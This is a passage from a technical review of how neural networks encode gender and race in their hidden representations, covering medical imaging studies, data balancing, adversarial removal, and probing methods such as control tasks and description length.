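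In scans, the overlap comes from anatomy. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart from 99,909 Stanford patients. The networks identified sex with an AUROC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at a second hospital system, Cedars-Sinai. They estimated age with an average error of 7.4 years at Stanford and 9.3 at Cedars-Sinai. The structure of the heart differs between the sexes and changes with age, and a network that assesses the heart has to represent that structure. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

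Systems that recognise individuals are an extreme case because each person usually has one gender, so resampling cannot make each identity occur equally often with both. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) probed the representations that such systems use to authenticate people by voice, typing, eye movements or gait. Probes on two voice models identified gender with 86.1% and 94.8% accuracy. On a gait dataset with 320 men and 320 women, accuracy ranged from 61.9% to 70.4%, depending on the network.

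### Encoders trained earlier on other data

Researchers often balance only the last dataset a network is trained on. Wang and colleagues' network, for example, had already been trained on ImageNet, which nobody had balanced for this purpose. They first trained the new last layer and then adjusted the whole network at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the rate for the new layer. Training at such a low rate can do little to replace the features the network learned from ImageNet.

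The same problem can arise with *foundation models*, large networks pretrained for reuse in many tasks. *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an analysis of one such model on 127,118 chest X-rays. The researchers found that the features related to disease detection differed significantly between men and women, and between Asian and Black patients. If a hospital kept this encoder fixed and trained a new head on balanced data, those features would not change.

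Pretraining probably isn't the main source of the problem. Meister and colleagues obtained similar results with networks pretrained on other datasets, so the gender cues do not depend on ImageNet specifically. Networks can also learn protected attributes without any pretraining.

### Features the task does not need

A simple calculation shows why a network may keep information that it has no use for. Suppose the head computes a single score, w · h(x), and converts it into a probability p that the label y is positive. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation is

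(p − y) · w.

This gradient always points along w or directly against it, so only changes to the representation along w affect the loss. In a representation of 300 numbers, information about race can remain in the other 299 directions without increasing the task loss. A penalty on large weights may shrink some of this information, but the penalty isn't specific to race.

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen used artificial images with controlled colour, texture and shape to test what happens to features that are irrelevant to the label. Training partly suppressed these features but did not eliminate them. A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found that how a network represents a feature also depends on properties such as its complexity and when the network learns it, so the strength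 of a feature in the representation is a poor guide to its importance for the task.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, looked for the same effect in photographs of faces. They trained a small convolutional network to classify about 23,000 faces by gender and then probed its last hidden layer for race. The probe was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost unrelated in these data (Cramér's V was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the dataset was close to balanced without any intervention.

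They then trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and probed them with faces of four races. The probes predicted race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy. Race did not vary within any of these training sets, so the networks can't have learned it as a clue to gender. Presumably the features that help distinguish men's faces from women's also vary with race. The experiment doesn't show how much of the leakage comes from these shared features and how much from features that the gender task never uses.

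Other tasks gave similar results. A network trained to predict the score of a Yelp review revealed the review's author, out of 137 users, 33.1% of the time, compared with 15.9% for guessing the most prolific user. One trained to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes revealed the kind of scene, out of 365, 31.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention*, examined networks that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. A single linear layer applied to the last hidden layer recovered 25 other medical conditions with an average AUROC of about 0.7, and could also predict gender. Some of these conditions, such as chronic kidney disease, had almost no association with death in the data, so an attribute can leak even when it is only weakly associated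 with the label. The networks may still have used this information, because blood values that indicate chronic kidney disease may also help to identify acute kidney failure, which raises the risk of death.

Leakage also depends on the network. In one of Khan and colleagues' datasets, which has gait recordings of 53 people, probes on five networks identified gender with 50.2% to 70.4% accuracy. The sample is small, but the networks all received the same kind of data. On eye movements, a network trained to place recordings of the same person close together leaked more than one trained to pick a person from a fixed list (77.8% against 57.6%). Label balance would not explain differences like these.

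### Race in medical images

Medical images are harder to explain, because radiologists can't tell a patient's race from them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from several kinds of scan. On chest X-rays, the networks identified Asian, Black and white patients with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 within each of three datasets, and 0.91 to 0.98 when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. The AUROC was 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

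These figures come from networks trained to find race, so they describe the images and not the hidden layers of a diagnostic model. But MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) reports that diagnostic models are very good at predicting gender and age, even though nobody trained them to.

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations one by one. First they tried to predict race without the image, from characteristics that might differ between groups:

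| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.57 and 0.61 in two datasets |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

None of these comes close to the networks' scores. The networks could also predict race from altered images. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at 0.96 in one dataset and 0.94 in another. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The networks could still predict race after a filter had removed so much structure that the radiologists could no longer recognise the image as an X-ray. Training on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also made little difference.

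In a test that comes close to balancing the labels, a network trained on chest X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases across races identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.75. That is well below the usual 0.94 to 0.97 for that group and dataset, but far above chance. Disease seems not to explain the drop, because the AUROC for Black patients was still about 0.95 among patients with no disease finding. Balancing usually shrinks the training set, which could explain at least part of the drop.

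Gichoya and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the networks do not rely on proxies. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that none of the characteristics they measured is enough alone or in the combinations they tried. A diagnosis or a body-mass index summarizes a body crudely, and the image may contain more detailed information about the same thing. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

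Duffy and colleagues instead added a confounder deliberately. They built training sets of heart ultrasounds in which sex predicted race to varying degrees. When white and non-white patients were each 50% men, a network distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.57. When nearly all the white patients were men and nearly all the non-white patients were women, the AUROC approached the level for predicting sex. Across their experiments with sex and age, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Changing the racial mix had little effect on the AUROC for sex, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

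This shows that a network can appear to recognise race when it mostly recognises sex or age, but not that this happened with the X-rays. In the real Cedars-Sinai data, matching the sexes lowered the AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.57, so sex explained very little. Medical history may explain more, since a list of patients' other illnesses predicted race with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the networks did from the videos. But race was hard to recognise in these ultrasounds, while the X-ray networks reached an AUROC of 0.97. A confounder that predicts race with an AUROC of about 0.6 would leave most of the X-ray networks' performance unexplained.

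How hospitals take X-rays is a better candidate. Gichoya and colleagues assumed that two of their datasets came from places that imaged all patients the same way, presumably regardless of race. One was MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital. According to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), 60.5% of the frontal images in that dataset came from portable machines, and the patients came disproportionately from intensive care and emergency departments. The procedure was therefore not the same for everyone. If some racial groups are more likely than others to have a portable X-ray, a network can use the look of the image as a proxy for race, and this proxy may work at other hospitals too.

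*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) showed that such technical settings affect the prediction of race. Mitigating their influence also reduced underdiagnosis bias, where a model misses disease more often in some groups. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between settings and race, because changing how the model handled the settings changed its diagnoses.

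*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how sets of radiology images differ, and applies it to a network trained on X-rays from white, Asian and Black patients, with 5,000 X-rays from each group. It concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race. But describing how two sets differ doesn't measure how much each difference contributes to the network's accuracy, so "largely" is too strong. Using equal numbers of X-rays from each group also did not equalise how the hospitals had taken them.

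*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) studied networks that outline the heart in MRI scans. Classifiers predicted race very accurately from the scans, even with the heart removed, but did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. They relied mainly on fat under the skin and on image artefacts. The hidden representations of the outlining networks also encoded race, although fat near the edge of the image has no obvious use in outlining the heart.

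*An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* (2023) found information about race in breast MRI features that people had designed by hand, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. According to *AI alignment in medical imaging* (2026), it is still unclear exactly how models predict demographic groups. Differences in imaging probably account for part of the result for chest X-rays, and the rest may combine many small differences in bodies, health and care.

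### What more balancing could remove

Balancing works on a proxy feature if someone has labelled it. In the cooking example, one could keep 30 photographs with children and 40 without for each gender. This leaves 140 of the 200 photographs, and the presence of children no longer predicts gender. But the number of combinations to fill doubles with each yes-or-no proxy. One yes-or-no label, two genders and k proxies give 2^(k+2) combinations. With ten proxies that is 4,096, and the balanced version of imSitu, with its 14,684 training images, would have fewer than four images per combination on average. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that balancing for proxies made associations between gender and occupation worse, even with a billion images.

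Imaging settings are a more promising target, because there are fewer of them and hospitals often record them with the scan. A researcher can match patients by machine, view and department, much as Duffy and colleagues matched them by sex, but only on settings that were recorded.

One can also balance the pretraining data, at least where the attribute is known. That would stop an encoder from inheriting associations between labels and gender, but not necessarily from recognising gender, since the CLIP models trained on balanced data could still tell men from women about as well as those trained on unbalanced data.

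When a feature needed for the task also reveals gender or race, balancing the data can't separate the two kinds of information, though changing the input sometimes can. Treating *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* as the same word would remove the strongest clue to gender from the German résumés with almost no loss of meaning, and cropping an MRI scan around the heart removes much of the information about race. But no similar change can remove the information about race in the heart's structure when the diagnosis depends on that structure.

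Balancing also cannot remove features that a network keeps without needing them. Song and Shmatikov used training sets that each contained only one race, so race and gender could not be associated, yet the probe's accuracy for race fell by at most 1.4 percentage points.

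## Adversarial training from 2015, and what later probes recovered

Balancing the data leaves gender and race in the hidden layers, so researchers also tried penalising the encoder for keeping them. In adversarial training, a second classifier, the *adversary*, learns to predict the protected attribute from the representation, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. The technique comes from *domain adaptation*, in which a network trained on labelled examples of one kind, such as synthetic images, has to work on another kind, such as real photographs. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained an encoder so that a classifier could not tell the two kinds apart. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the same idea to gender and race.

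### Two losses and a reversed gradient

The head and the adversary both receive the representation h(x), and each has its own loss, L_task for the head and L_adv for the adversary. Training repeats these steps for each batch of examples:

1. The encoder computes the representations, and the head and the adversary make their predictions.
2. The head's weights change to lower L_task.
3. The adversary's weights change to lower L_adv.
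4. The encoder's weights change to lower L_task − λ · L_adv, which helps the head and raises the adversary's loss.

λ sets how much weight hiding the attribute gets in the encoder's training, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Without the task loss, the encoder could map everyone to the same vector, which would hide the attribute perfectly but be useless.

Steps 3 and 4 push the same loss in opposite directions, but standard software lowers one loss for the whole network. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a *gradient-reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal coming back from the adversary by −λ, so the encoder learns to raise the loss that the adversary learns to lower. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which describes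 a later version, multiplies the signal by −1 and puts λ on the adversary's loss instead, so λ also scales the adversary's own updates.

A linear adversary shows what the encoder learns from this signal. Suppose the adversary computes a score v · h(x) and converts it into a probability q that the person is a woman, with a = 1 for women and a = 0 for men. If the head is linear too, with weights w and probability p for the label y, the encoder receives the gradient

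(p − y) · w − λ (q − a) · v.

If q is 0.8 for a woman, the second term pushes her vector against v, towards the men's side. If q is 0.2 for a man, it pushes his vector equally far towards the women's side. This brings the two groups closer along v, but the adversary doesn't push the vectors in any other direction.

If the adversary is nearly certain and correct, q − a is close to zero, so the push is too small to teach the encoder much, even though the representation is full of information about gender. If the adversary has learned nothing, v does not point towards that information. Edwards and Storkey described both problems. They alternated between updating the adversary and the rest of the network, and sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%.

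They tested the method on American census records, with gender as the protected attribute, and on hospital records, with race. It gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the demographic parity gap than the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues across most of the range they tried. But they judged the method by its decisions and did not train a new probe on the finished representation. They proved that the best possible adversary sets an upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier of the same type, but they called it unrealistic to expect training to produce that adversary.

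### Removing gender from photographs

Wang and colleagues added adversaries, which were gender classifiers, to their object and activity classifiers at three places: the image itself, the fourth block of layers (conv4) and the fifth (conv5). At the image, a separate network learned a mask that hid pixels, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. For all three, they trained the adversary first so that its signal would be useful from the start, and gave it equal numbers of men and women in every batch.

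They compared the adversaries with blurring people, blacking them out, and adding random noise to the last hidden layer. These are the results on COCO, where leakage is the accuracy of a new probe on the model's output scores:

| Method | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.53 | 9.29 | 51.81 |
| People blurred | 68.19 | 8.20 | 50.26 |
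| People's outlines blacked out | 65.72 | 5.96 | 48.72 |
| Rectangles around people blacked out | 64.00 | 5.29 | 41.81 |
| Adversary at the image | 68.49 | 8.02 | 52.82 |
| Adversary at conv4 | 66.66 | 6.54 | 51.08 |
| Adversary at conv5 | 64.92 | 4.57 | 52.54 |
| Balanced data | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| Balanced data and adversary at conv5 | 54.91 | 2.51 | 38.98 |

The adversary at conv5 gave the best trade-off. It more than halved amplification while lowering F1 by 1.2 points, whereas blacking out rectangles reduced amplification less and lowered F1 by almost 12 points. On imSitu, the adversary lowered amplification from 20.47 to 6.63 and F1 by 2.3 points. Adversarial training was the only approach that consistently did better than adding noise. In a version of the COCO model that predicts gender along with objects, it cut amplification from 12.85 to 4.81, compared with 13.15 for a correction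 method from 2017.

Wang and colleagues report reductions in amplification of 53% on COCO and 67% on imSitu, though one passage mistakenly calls them reductions in model leakage. Model leakage fell from 70.5% to 64.9% on COCO, which removed about 27% of the probe's advantage over chance. On imSitu it fell from 76.9% to 62.7%, which removed about 53%.

On COCO, balancing alone lowered leakage by 7.2 points and the adversary alone by 5.5, but the two together lowered it by 15.6. The F1 score fell by 14.8 points, mostly because balancing discarded so many images. On imSitu, the combination lowered leakage to 57.5% and amplification to 4.64.

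These probes tested only the output scores. The results are good evidence of what the outputs reveal about gender, but they don't show that the hidden layer, conv5, contains no gender information, because a head can learn not to use information that is still present there.

### A new probe on the tweets

Elazar and Goldberg trained their tweet classifiers with gradient reversal on balanced data, and the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% in every task, as intended. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its vectors. In the sentiment model, the adversary's accuracy for race was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the probe reached 56.0%. The probe and the adversary had the same architecture and were trained and tested on the same tweets. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe was right 59.7% of the time.

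The other tasks gave the same pattern:

| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy without → with adversary | Probe without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage of race in the sentiment model, but only about a sixth of the leakage of gender. The adversary's own accuracy did not reflect this difference.

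Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer, raising λ, or using several adversaries with different random starting weights. The next table gives the probe's distance from 50%, in points:

| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, with 300 hidden units and λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
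| One, with 500 to 8,000 hidden units | 6.2–8.1 | 5.4–8.9 | 4.3–10.2 |
| One, with λ from 0.5 to 3 | 6.8–10.2 | 4.9–7.8 | 4.8–8.5 |
| One, with λ = 5 | Task not learned | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Two or three | 6.5–7.4 | 4.9–6.4 | 6.7–8.8 |
| Five | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Training with five adversaries gave the lowest leakage for race and gender, but no setting removed it completely. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the task. Changing an adversary's size or its weight in training had no consistent effect. For age, an adversary with 500 hidden units left 4.3 points of leakage, while one with 5,000 left 10.2, which was more than with no adversary. Variation between training runs may explain some of this, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

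On the unbalanced sentiment data, one ordinary adversary lowered race leakage from 23.5 points to 10.6, and five adversaries lowered it to 8.6. With larger adversaries, leakage stayed between 13.8 and 19.4 points. Resetting the adversary at intervals, adding layers to it, and first training it alone for a while also did not help.

One possible explanation was that the encoder and adversary had overfit, removing the protected attribute from the training tweets' representations but not from those of new tweets. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Overfitting of this kind would have left the probes near 50% accuracy, but they reached between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the training tweets' representations still contained the attribute too.

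Rare words explain part of the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg trained the sentiment model ten times with different random seeds, and trained a new probe each time. They compared tweets on which at least nine probes agreed with tweets on which the probes split evenly. Words found only in the first group were rarer in the training data. A network updates a word's vector only when the word occurs, so the adversarial signal may have had too few chances to change the vectors of rare words. The tweets that the probes consistently got right included some with unusual spellings, such as "Bestfrand", and some with dialect grammar, such as "Going over Bae house".

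Most of the leakage, however, came from the way the LSTM combined the words, not from the word vectors. The researchers built a hybrid from the word vectors of an encoder trained with five adversaries and the LSTM of an encoder trained with none. A probe on this hybrid predicted race with 67.8% accuracy. When they swapped the parts, so that only the LSTM had been trained adversarially, accuracy was 59.3%.

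### Why an adversary at chance proves little

During training, the adversary has to keep up with an encoder that changes after every batch. Suppose one number in the representation is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the adversary has learned that positive means "woman". If the encoder reverses the signs, the adversary will be wrong every time. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder can reverse the signs again. The adversary's accuracy may average 50%, even though gender is perfectly readable at every moment. A probe trained afterwards would soon be right every time, because the encoder is then fixed.

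Real networks are unlikely to be this extreme, but the adversary's accuracy in the sentiment experiment did fluctuate around chance. Ganin and Lempitsky had already stated that the adversary's loss measures the difference between two groups only if the adversary is the best one for the current representation. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the groups look alike, or just that this adversary has not kept up with changes in the representation.

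If the adversary's falling behind is a large part of the problem, even a simple probe should be able to beat it, and it often can. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attributes during training, yet logistic regression, a linear method, still recovered a considerable amount about them afterwards. Liu and colleagues used a two-layer adversary to remove gender from a vector in their hospital summariser, but logistic regression on that vector still predicted gender well above chance. Gender remained almost completely recoverable from the average of the vectors across the prompt, which the adversary never received.

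The adversary's type also matters, because the encoder only has to defeat that type. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this on a different unwanted signal, in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Linear and nonlinear probes each recovered less of the signal after training against adversaries of their own type. A stronger adversary therefore does not always give better protection against every probe. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may uncover what a weak one missed, and proposes training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries.

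Raising λ puts more weight on defeating the current adversary, but doesn't make that adversary better at finding the attribute. It can also destabilize training. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) called their adversarial method "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings quickly made it diverge. Song and Shmatikov found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on the main task as well as on the protected attribute. They suspected that a strong adversarial term can overpower the rest of the training and become counterproductive. They also developed a transformation of the censored vectors that made the attribute easier to predict again.

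### Adversaries that differ from one another

Using several adversaries helps less if they all learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a loss to keep them apart. If Uᵢ and Uⱼ hold the hidden-layer values of adversaries i and j for a batch of examples, the extra loss is

λ_diff · Σ ‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of different adversaries,

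where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is zero when every hidden unit of one adversary is orthogonal to every hidden unit of the other across the batch. This encourages the adversaries to find race in different ways, so the encoder has to hide more than one clue.

Han and colleagues used the race-labelled tweets with the DeepMoji encoder, which they kept fixed, and trained two further layers on top of it. Their training data were skewed, with 80% of the tweets in one dialect happy and 80% of those in the other sad, but their test data were balanced. Besides leakage, they measured the difference between the two groups' true positive rates and between their true negative rates. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

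| Method | Sentiment accuracy | True positive gap | True negative gap | Probe on last hidden layer | Probe on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |
| Linear erasure | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |

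The diverse adversaries cut the true positive gap by almost three quarters, made the results more consistent from run to run, and raised accuracy on the balanced test. But a linear probe on the hidden layer predicted race almost as well as before. Linear erasure, which removes from the finished vectors the directions that predict race, left much less leakage in the hidden layer but larger gaps in the decisions.

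Han and colleagues attribute the result partly to the fixed encoder, and argue that the adversarial loss would have to train the whole network to have any chance of removing race from it. The fixed encoder probably helps to explain the result, but it can't be the whole reason, because the two trainable layers above it could have discarded the information about race, and the adversaries' loss rewarded them for doing so. The network seems instead to have learned a head that uses race less. The results on COCO may have a similar explanation, since those probes also tested outputs.

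### Larger re-tests

In *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues tested eight methods, including gradient reversal, on six collections of tabular data about criminal defendants, bank customers, borrowers and census respondents. They varied the weight on fairness from 0 to 1 in eleven steps and repeated everything on 15 splits of the data. They used *AutoML*, software that searches through many kinds of classifier and their settings, instead of a single probe. They fitted about 225,000 models and ran 110,000 AutoML fits.

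Judged by decisions alone, most of the methods were about equally good, and a higher weight on fairness made the decisions fairer. The methods differed much more in how well AutoML could predict the protected attribute from their representations. As the weight rose, these predictions approached chance for methods that add randomness to the representation or restrict it to a few discrete values, but they stayed well above chance at many or all settings for gradient reversal and the other methods with continuous, deterministic representations. On the records of criminal defendants, gradient reversal at high weights produced mostly fair decisions, but AutoML could still predict ethnicity from its representation.

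Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak head can produce this combination. When the label and the attribute are associated, a head that predicts the label poorly will also make more similar predictions across groups, whatever the representation contains.

They also give a theorem to explain why removal is so hard. Take a network without randomness whose activation function is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, as with the sigmoid. If each layer maps different inputs to different vectors, no layer loses anything, and every representation Z contains as much information about the attribute S as the input X:

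I(Z; S) = I(X; S).

But a one-to-one activation is not enough to make a layer one-to-one, because the layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If all the weights for one feature are zero, that feature disappears. The theorem therefore also requires weights that keep all inputs distinct, and adversarial training could in principle learn weights that don't. The result also concerns an ideal probe with unlimited precision, and a real classifier may fail to find information that is present. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge this last limit, and note that the theorem does not cover ReLU, a common activation that turns all negative numbers into zero. A ReLU version of gradient reversal leaked too, so their experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

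In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) got an even clearer result on chest X-rays. They tried to remove the patient's sex from networks that detect an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, using gradient reversal at eight strengths, with five random seeds each. Probes still identified sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for untreated networks. A version that also gave the adversary the diagnosis was no better at removing sex. Yet the gap between men and women in positive predictions for fluid in the lungs was 0.07, against 0.15 for the untreated networks in their main experiment.

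Several adversaries together did better in a smaller trial with a single seed. Depending on the setting, they lowered the AUROC for sex to 0.52–0.77 and the AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.84 to 0.81–0.83. The strongest setting met the researchers' criterion for removal on the test data but failed it on the development data.

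## How tests of a representation became stricter after 2019

A new probe can find information that an adversary missed, but its score also depends on its design, the amount of training data and the quality of the labels. In 2019 and 2020, researchers proposed selectivity, description length and usable information, three measures that take the probe into account. The first two came from research on how language models represent grammar, so they need some adapting for gender and race.

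### A probing procedure

The following steps combine precautions from several studies:

1. Choose the vector to test, freeze the encoder, and save that vector for every input. If a hospital plans to store the average of the hidden states, test the average and not the last state.
2. Divide the people, not the records, into training, validation and test sets. All of one person's tweets or scans then fall into the same set, so the probe can't score well by recognising individuals.
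3. In each set, balance the attribute within each task label. With two sentiments and two genders, this means four groups of equal size.
4. Train new probes on the saved vectors, at least one linear (such as logistic regression) and one nonlinear (such as a network with one or two hidden layers). Start from fresh weights, not from the adversary's, and choose the settings on the validation set.
5. Score each probe on the test set. Report the accuracy with a 95% interval, next to the accuracy of guessing, which is 1/k for k groups of equal size.

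If people contribute several records each, the usual formula gives a confidence interval for accuracy that is too narrow. A better way is to draw people at random with replacement, recompute the accuracy on their records, and repeat this thousands of times.

Liu and colleagues followed most of these steps in their audit of hospital summaries. They divided the patients into sets first, then drew a sample from each set. They balanced the samples only by race, because a summary has no task label. On the adversarially trained vector, the 95% interval for their linear probe's accuracy ran from 18.8% to 21.9%. Guessing gives 20%, so the probe may have done no better than chance, but the data are also compatible with a gain of nearly two points.

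The same margin weakens another of their findings. After they removed the main directions of variation from the saved vectors, a nonlinear probe scored 21.2%, which they describe as above chance. With 2,500 test cases, guessing would score between 18.4% and 21.6% about 95% of the time.

A fuller audit also tests each task label separately, to catch conditional leakage.

### What a high score means

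If a probe correctly identifies gender for 75% of people outside its training data, anyone with the same vectors and enough labelled examples from the same population could do about as well. That matters for privacy even if the model doesn't use the information. Testing whether the model's decisions depend on that information requires changing the representation and observing the output.

The score also doesn't show what information the probe used. A vector that encodes grassy sports fields will help a probe predict "man", even if it doesn't represent gender itself. The result applies only to the vector and population tested, as the experiments on hospital summaries and PAN16 tweets showed.

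### Control tasks and selectivity

A large enough probe may learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a second task that they could solve only by memorising. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using vectors from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe's *selectivity* is

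selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way of restraining networks by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

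Comparing layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

In a demographic audit, the equivalent control assigns random labels to people instead of words. In PAN16, for example, one could give each author a random gender and apply it to all their tweets. If the probe's training and test sets share authors, the probe can learn to recognise them and score well on this control. If the sets share no authors, the score has to be about 50%, because nothing in the training data reveals a new author's random label. Splitting the data by person therefore already prevents this kind of memorising.

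Controls are still useful for characteristics that the training and test sets share, such as the hospital or the X-ray machine. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would suit this problem. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes every other pattern. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. An auditor could similarly shuffle race labels among patients in the same hospital department. A probe that beats this control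 must have detected more than each department's racial mix.

The original control task has drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the task does not resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. A method that probes a language model through prompts scored 74.48% on the control. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that the representation itself may help with the random task, for instance by identifying the word, so a high control score isn't always due to the probe.

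*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. That inference is too strong for gender and race, because a probe can be highly selective while relying entirely on a proxy feature.

### Description length

Two representations may allow equally accurate probes even though one makes the attribute much easier to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference by using the probe to compress labels. For example, Alice might know everyone's vector and gender, while Bob knows only the vectors, and she wants to send him the genders in as few bits as possible. If they both have a probe that assigns probability p to a person's correct gender, Alice needs about −log₂ p bits for that person.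 That is one bit when the probe is guessing and p is 0.5, and 0.32 bits when p is 0.8.

Bob also needs the probe, so its cost has to count. In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without any probe, then both of them train the same probe on these labels and use it for the next block. They retrain after every block. For K possible labels and S − 1 further blocks, the total length is

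L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in the next block | their vectors), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1,

where θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first i blocks.

If the genders of 1,000 people, half of them women, are sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600, the first block takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 for each person in the second block and 0.8 in the third, these blocks take 221 and 193 bits, for a total of 514. With another representation, the probe may learn nothing from the first 100 people but still reach 0.8 for the last 600, which brings the total to 593 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the probe needs fewer examples to predict gender from the first representation.

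Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

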